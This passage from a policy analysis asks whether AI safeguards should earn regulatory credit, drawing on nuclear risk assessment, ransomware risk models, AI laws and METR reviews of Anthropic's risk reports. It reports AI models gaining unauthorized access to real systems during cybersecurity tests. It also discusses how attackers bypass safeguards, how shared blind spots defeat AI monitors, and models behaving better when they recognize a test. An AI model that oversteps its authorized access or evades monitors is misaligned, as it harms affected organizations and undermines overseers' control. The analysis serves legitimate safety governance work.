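| Running malicious code | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Spreading through the network | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Encrypting the data | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Four other steps, combined | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Whole attack succeeds | 0.064 | 0.104 |
| Average damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |

The damage without AI is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, since only about 30 percent of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The baseline is therefore

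10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The same multiplication with the AI figures gives about $245 million, or 2.4 times as much. The increase comes from several modest changes. Five slightly easier steps together raise the chance of success by more than 60 percent, and increases in gangs, attempts and damage account for the rest.

This product is useful for seeing how the model works, but it is not the team's estimate. Murray and colleagues consider it statistically unsound to combine most likely values in this way. They drew 100,000 sets of values from the distributions, with these results:

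| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the $102 million baseline is a simple product, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI adds nothing. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second row is probably closer to what attackers could now use.

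The upper end of the first range is about 200 times the lower end. If the distribution were log-normal, that would be an error factor of about 14. Reviewers thought a factor of 5 was too small for the Reactor Safety Study. Even this range covers only the uncertainty that the estimators reported.

The estimated effect of AI in this scenario rests entirely on judgment. Ten quantities change when the gangs get AI, and the team found no objective data linking benchmark scores to any of them. The benchmark tasks are sometimes only loosely related to the quantities. With no better option, the team based the share of victims who pay on a benchmark of hacking puzzles, because some of the puzzles involve encryption.

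The team worked out the baseline from data and its own assumptions, and a human expert reviewed it. The figures with AI in both tables came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team used to simulate five different experts. Nine human experts had worked through this scenario, making 50 estimates each per round, but repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken far too long. The model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 percent lower. The human estimates also implied a much larger increase in total risk, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. The choice of estimator can therefore matter more than AI's effect on any one step. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and offer them so that critics can say which ones they dispute.

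### Adding a safeguard

The scenario assumes that the gangs have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities. The team left out safeguards because people could still bypass those on leading models. It explains that an analyst can include them by adding another factor, the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

By the simple products above, AI adds $143 million a year in harm ($245 million − $102 million). Suppose a developer's safeguards cut the chance of access to 0.3. The added harm falls to 0.3 × $143 million, or about $43 million, and the total falls to $145 million. The 0.3 should multiply only the harm that AI adds. An analyst who multiplied the whole $245 million by 0.3 would get $74 million, less than the $102 million in harm that the gangs caused without AI.

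This is the same kind of credit as for the portable generator, and it has the same weakness. If one gang posts a way past the safeguards online, all twelve can use it, just as bad fuel can stop every diesel. The expected harm might still be $43 million, but some years would have almost no added harm and others would have all of it. The gangs could also switch to a model with published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which anyone can run and strip of its safeguards. If that model is nearly as capable, the first developer's safeguards prevent very little harm, however well they work.

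Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) already include a factor of this kind in their model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. It is 1 for a system that anyone can use through the developer's public interface, below 1 if the developer restricts access, and possibly above 1 if the developer publishes the weights. Their values are illustrative, and they say their evidence is weakest for this factor.

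Crime statistics won't show whether a safeguard reduces harm. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime losses, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that prevented $1 billion of harm a year would lower the total by 0.2 percent, a change too small to detect.

### Bayesian networks and thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks as a way to determine when a risk becomes intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities showing how it depends on the variables that feed into it. When analysts get new evidence about one variable, they can update the rest. The paper's example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. It breaks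 phishing down into factors such as how realistic the messages are, how well criminals choose their targets, how many messages they send, and how well defenses work.

A small invented network shows the arithmetic. Analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that a new AI system can write convincing personal messages. If it can, 3 percent of recipients will fall for them, and otherwise 1 percent, so the expected rate is 2 percent. The developer then runs a test that a capable system passes 90 percent of the time and an incapable one 20 percent of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is capable becomes

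(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

and the expected rate rises to about 2.6 percent. If the regulator had set a limit of 2.5 percent, one test result would have taken the system over it.

Most companies' thresholds instead describe a capability, and reaching it triggers extra precautions regardless of the resulting harm. A network connects the test to the harm and could include a safeguard as another variable. But someone still has to supply the probabilities of 90, 20, 3 and 1 percent, and if these are guesses, the network's precise calculations won't make them more reliable.

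### The missing deterministic half

Even with better estimates, AI would still lack an equivalent of design-basis analysis. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers can't yet provide one, because nobody has a complete blueprint of a trained model's internal logic. Good behavior in the laboratory doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. They call for research into AI components that engineers can prove safe, at least for the most severe risks.

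In the meantime, Touzet and colleagues suggest a process much like reactor licensing. Regulators would require developers to model their risks, and independent experts would audit the models. Before allowing deployment, regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limits to policymakers. Until the proofs exist, though, regulators who followed this plan would have to rely on the risk estimate more heavily than the NRC relies on a PRA.

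### What the law requires

Current AI laws mostly require developers to assess risk and let them choose the method. None has an equivalent of Regulatory Guide 1.174 that would let a developer have a requirement relaxed by calculating how much a safeguard lowers risk.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code calls for risk modeling and risk estimation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that the Code asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on which methods qualify. A developer could plausibly use any of the methods above.

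The Code does let a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Weaker safeguards could disqualify the new model, but a developer can't meet the standard by showing that a new safeguard offsets a more dangerous capability.

The Act itself gives developers a broader way to contest a model's classification as posing systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Under Article 52, the developer can argue that the model exceptionally does not, because of its "specific characteristics". If the European Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving new reasons.

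Article 52 doesn't specify whether safeguards count as characteristics of the model. A developer would have a better argument for a refusal trained into the model than for a filter on its servers, which it could switch off without changing the model. If either counted, the safeguard would exempt the developer from the systemic-risk duties, which include keeping risks under control. Reactor regulation avoids this problem by requiring the owner to maintain any compensating measure that was the basis for regulatory relief.

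California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 covers developers based on their computing power and revenue, so a low risk estimate doesn't exempt a developer.

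The definition is also a poor match for the available estimates. SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, while the ransomware model totals the losses from a year of attacks, each costing less than $1 million. AI could therefore add $2 billion a year to ransomware losses without any single attack coming near the legal threshold.

### What developers promise

Developers' frameworks give safeguards credit, usually without quantifying it. A company tests a model for a dangerous capability and, if the model has it, adds safeguards before release. Murray and colleagues object that the company never measures the risk, so it can't show how much the safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework zero percent on one criterion because the framework set no numerical targets for the safeguards on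 a deployed model.

The companies' triggers also differ. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Only Google DeepMind's wording leaves obvious room for a calculated risk reduction, but it doesn't specify how large "severe" is.

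A favorable result in a company's risk report can satisfy the company's own policy, but it doesn't change what the law requires. The company can also rewrite the policy. Anthropic's framework once listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk and deferred setting a threshold. In February 2026 the company dropped the category without having set a threshold, although it continued to test for the capability.

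## Whether AI risk estimates meet the conditions for regulatory credit

A developer that writes its own policy can give a safeguard as much credit as it likes, but a regulator would need better grounds for relaxing a legal requirement. Nuclear practice suggests what those grounds are. Analysts should be able to list most of the ways the system can fail, have failure data for the main ones, follow an agreed standard, and submit their work to independent reviewers. The risk model has to match the system in use, and the regulator needs an accepted goal to compare the result with. Even then, safety can't rest on a single layer of protection, and someone has to keep checking after approval.

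In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance discussed most of these conditions. The discussion focused on catastrophic misuse of AI and, to a lesser extent, on loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them.

### Listing the failures

A PRA works best when analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues think analysts cannot do this for the most advanced AI systems, which do many kinds of work in settings nobody has defined. There is also no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. The workshop therefore suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can help compare two safeguards, but a regulator needs an upper bound to judge whether a system is safe enough.

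Cyberattacks come closest to meeting the condition. Analysts can check an attack scenario against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Nothing similar exists for biological and chemical weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of its own models, at least claims completeness explicitly. Its argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) has eight parts, and the seventh is that "Threat modeling is sufficient". The company also lists reasons for doubt, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Reactor analysts also miss things, as they did at Davis-Besse, but the equipment they assess doesn't gain new capabilities between assessments.

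### Failure data and what to divide it by

The public record of AI incidents is poor. According to Jackson and colleagues, developers tend to publicize successes, estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether an attacker used AI. The baseline for comparison is also disappearing, because once most attackers use AI routinely, nobody can observe how well they would do without it. Researchers may have to recruit people for experiments to find out.

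The best counterevidence is that developers have begun to publish failures in some detail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth in transcripts the search had missed, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

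In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Count | Failures per transcript or run |
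|---|---|
| Three incidents in the first 141,000 transcripts | 2×10⁻⁵ |
| Four incidents in 481 million transcripts | 8×10⁻⁹ |
| Nine of the institute's 43 runs | 0.21 |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. The counts cover different models and somewhat different behavior, but most of the gap comes from the rates' different denominators. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Engineers divide a diesel generator's failures to start by the number of attempts to start it, but there is no agreed equivalent of an attempt for these AI rates. The testers had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so none of these rates measures how well those safeguards work.

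Combining the data for each step of an attack would be a problem even if the data were good. Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modeling these dependencies is laborious, because ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related.

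Suppose an attack has five steps, and analysts think AI will give each a success rate of either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability. If the uncertainties are independent, the attack's expected chance of success is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. If one underlying ability determines all five, it is

(0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵) ÷ 2 = 31 percent

This is the same effect as the one for two valves with a shared failure estimate, and it nearly doubles the risk.

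### How much a clean test record proves

Developers can test an AI system far more often than an owner can test a diesel generator. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure probability that a clean record leaves open, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

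The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure probability still possible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

A developer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to support a claim of 10⁻⁶. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6×10⁻⁶. Two diesels tested every two months would take 250,000 years to provide that many trials, but a developer could run its trials automatically in a reasonable time.

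Making the trials independent is difficult. Suppose the developer writes 3,000 different requests and runs each one 1,000 times. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the request, the developer has effectively run only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million.

Attackers cause a worse problem because they search for failures. If one request in a million gets past a safeguard, an attacker who tries 10,000 random requests a day will need about 100 days to find one, and a skilled attacker will need less. The attacker can then reuse that request, and the safeguard will fail nearly every time. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test also breaks the assumption.

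Public use also tests a model. In March 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Six weeks without a catastrophe proves almost nothing by itself, because it rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 26 a year. The record is useful mainly because smaller incidents would probably have come before a catastrophe, which is also the reasoning behind the NRC's precursor program. But METR also noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught.

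Jackson and colleagues recognize that nobody can check a model of catastrophes against events that haven't happened, so they suggest testing parts of the model instead. Researchers could, for example, give some novice hackers access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare the measured effect of access with the effect assumed in the risk model. They also suggest checking whether the model's result changes much when analysts vary the inputs. A model can pass that check and still be wrong, but a regulator would at least know which guesses affect the result most.

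### Methods without a standard

The NRC accepted PRA arguments for longer repair times in the mid-1980s, long before the 2009 industry standard it now endorses. Credit is therefore possible without a standard, but each request is harder to judge. For AI, Jackson and colleagues report no agreement even on whether to use fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks for a given risk. If two groups model the same risk with different structures, someone has to work out how to compare their results.

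Workshop participants mostly expected the field to use several models and saw this as an advantage. Two models' estimates of yearly damage may differ tenfold even when both models rank the same safeguard higher. That shared ranking would help a developer choose between safeguards, but it would not help a regulator apply a limit like the one on ΔCDF, which depends on the size of the change.

Anthropic states the main claims of its misalignment argument in words rather than numbers. It calls one severe kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If those phrases meant 1 to 5 percent and 50 to 70 percent, the chance of unmitigated harm would be between 0.3 and 2.5 percent. A new monitoring system could raise the chance of mitigation from 50 to 70 percent, which would cut the remaining risk by 40 percent without changing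 the wording.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing companies' claims about loss of control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that these claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no settled method can measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first, so that companies and independent scientists can base standards on it. Reactor regulation developed in roughly that order. The Reactor Safety Study contained many questionable numbers, but its methods were detailed enough for the Lewis committee to find the control-rod calculation and explain what was wrong with it.

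### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers have made more progress on independent review than on any other condition. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Anthropic's deployed models and was published in October 2025 with an internal review and one by METR. The following spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

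In one of these reviews, METR (2026) concluded in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which examines Anthropic's August report, is more directly relevant to credit. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld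 from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A regulator could accept that conclusion about total risk and still have no basis for crediting the safeguards. A very small reactor may be safe because it contains little radioactive material, whatever the quality of its cooling system, but that argument fails if the owner builds a larger one. Similarly, the argument that an AI system is safe because its capabilities are limited fails as those capabilities grow, and AI developers are trying to increase them.

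For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Access has since improved. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

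For its November publications, METR had extensive non-public data from Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of July 15 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is more useful than one about whether a company takes safety seriously, because it concerns a particular threshold on a particular date.

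But outsiders can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment about what it shows. A regulator with the legal right to see all the evidence could solve this problem without making trade secrets public.

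METR's reviewers are arguably more independent than the industry teams that review reactor PRAs. But those teams grade against a standard, and METR has nothing comparable. The NRC can also reject an application if a finding is serious enough, while a developer can disagree with METR's findings and proceed.

The workshop participants thought developers should probably build the basic risk models, with outsiders free to challenge or extend them. They also thought an organization that sells services to a developer should not audit that developer later. Assigning evaluators at random could reduce such conflicts of interest. To protect sensitive details, the participants suggested publishing the general structure of a risk model but showing its exact numbers only to trusted technical bodies.

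Anthropic's risk report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but can hardly count as independent. Jackson and colleagues raise a similar concern about using AI models to simulate risk experts, since the estimates then come from the same kind of system the analysts are assessing.

### Matching the system in use

A reactor PRA has to represent the plant as it was built and as it runs, but an AI system can change much faster than a plant. Reviews of Anthropic's August report on the company's July models appeared 14 and 16 weeks after July 15. That is quick for a careful review, but a developer can change its systems considerably in that time.

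In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued for assessing a whole company periodically instead of each model at release. This makes sense for misalignment, because a company may give its strongest models important internal work before releasing them. But credit for a safeguard would still require evidence about the specific system it protects. Three thousand clean tests of one version count as evidence about the next only if the developer can show that the difference between the versions doesn't matter. Diesel generators stay much the same for decades, so their test records accumulate.

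Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for every assumption in a risk model and updating the model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. They want analysts to model the whole system, including the tools and interfaces around the AI model. Workshop participants worried that the field doesn't have enough resources to keep up.

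### An accepted goal

Nobody has decided how much AI risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues say the question calls for democratic deliberation. California's law defines how large a harm has to be to count as catastrophic but doesn't set an acceptable yearly probability for one.

Copying the NRC's number wouldn't work. Its objective for early death, 5×10⁻⁷ a year, protects people who live within a mile of a reactor. Everyone lives within reach of an AI system. Applied to 340 million Americans, the same individual risk would allow

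5×10⁻⁷ × 340 million = 170 deaths a year

A disaster that killed a million people about once every 5,900 years would also meet it. Some people might accept the first case and reject the second, so an AI goal would need to limit large disasters as well as individual risk. Whoever sets the goal would also have to decide whether it applies to each developer separately or to all developers combined.

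### Layers of protection and monitoring

Anthropic has several layers of protection. Its risk report describes monitoring that reviews models' internal work after the fact, isolated environments for training and testing, reviews of code changes, and security for the model weights. Whether one cause could defeat several of these layers remains unresolved.

Suppose two filters each miss one attack in 100. If they fail independently, an attack gets past both one time in 10,000. If half of the attacks that beat the first filter use a trick that also beats the second, about one in 200 gets through, 50 times as many. Developers often use AI models to monitor other AI models, and a shared blind spot could make both fail at once, like the bad fuel in the diesel example. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of its wider search had flagged.

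The four incidents also shared a cause. All happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and the configuration mistake removed the main barrier between the models and the internet. The testers had deliberately turned off another layer of protection, the cybersecurity safeguards. The most important protection left was the models' own restraint, which did not prevent the incidents.

Monitoring has led to corrections. Anthropic notified the affected organizations, and the UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety.

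But one of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. If a regulator had relaxed a requirement in January on the strength of monitoring, the requirement could have stayed relaxed for about seven months before anyone had a reason to question that decision. Monitoring is even harder for models with published weights.

### Three positions on credit

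The argument for giving no credit yet is that the list of dangers is open-ended, the available estimates probably omit part of the risk, and METR's reviewers attributed Anthropic's low risk mainly to something other than its safeguards. A developer would also choose which requirements to challenge and supply most of the evidence. The drawback is that a regulator would treat a developer with excellent safeguards the same as one with mediocre safeguards, provided both met the minimum.

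The main argument for giving credit now is that if safeguards never earn regulatory relief, developers have less reason to build more of them than the law requires, or to find out how well they work. Safeguards cost money and can annoy legitimate users. The nuclear record supports part of this argument, since the equipment-sorting rule rewards owners who model more hazards.

But immediate credit also rewards optimistic estimates, and developers could use it to justify releasing more dangerous models. In the ransomware example, AI added $143 million a year in harm, and safeguards that cut attackers' access to 0.3 reduced this to $43 million. With full credit for them, the developer could release a model capable of adding $477 million and still calculate that

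0.3 × $477 million = $143 million

If attackers soon found a way around the safeguards and the true figure was 0.9, the added harm would be about $429 million, three times what the regulator thought it had accepted.

Credit based on failure counts could also discourage honest reporting, because every incident a developer disclosed would weaken its case. Jackson and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers that disclose risks in good faith. They also cite NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which exists because companies were reluctant to share incident data directly with regulators.

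The third option is to give credit only for small, measured changes while other layers stay in place. Suppose a law required two people to review every conversation that software had flagged as possible help with a cyberattack, and a developer wanted to replace one of them with an automated check. Outsiders could write 3,000 varied attack conversations and mix them in with the real ones. If the remaining reviewer and the automated check together missed none of the 3,000, their miss rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, which is at most about one miss a year if 1,000 real attacks are flagged annually.

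Attackers would adapt, so the regulator could require new test attacks every month. It could also let the approval lapse whenever the developer changed the model. One reviewer and the developer's other safeguards would stay in place. If the automated check performed worse than expected, the developer could bring back the second reviewer within days.

This is the best of the three positions because it gives developers a reason to measure their safeguards without making a whole system's safety depend on an estimate. It also avoids some of the completeness problem, because a danger that the review process could never have caught is the same before and after the change and so cancels out, as the tsunami did in the diesel-testing example. Replacing the AI model itself, however, can change every capability and every safeguard at once. Very little then cancels out, so a regulator should not treat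 the replacement as a small change, even if the benchmark scores look similar.

The NRC also acted before models were complete, as its early approvals of longer repair times show. But the plants already had licenses based on conservative analysis of design-basis accidents, and most of the requirements from that analysis stayed in force. The NRC limited the size of each increase in risk, required defense in depth and safety margins, and made owners keep the measures they had received credit for. It could also inspect a plant, refuse the next request or order a shutdown.

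An AI regulator could fairly soon copy the limits on small changes and the duty to maintain credited safeguards. The conservative starting point is harder to copy because current AI laws contain few specific requirements that a developer could ask the regulator to relax, like the requirement for two human reviewers in the example.
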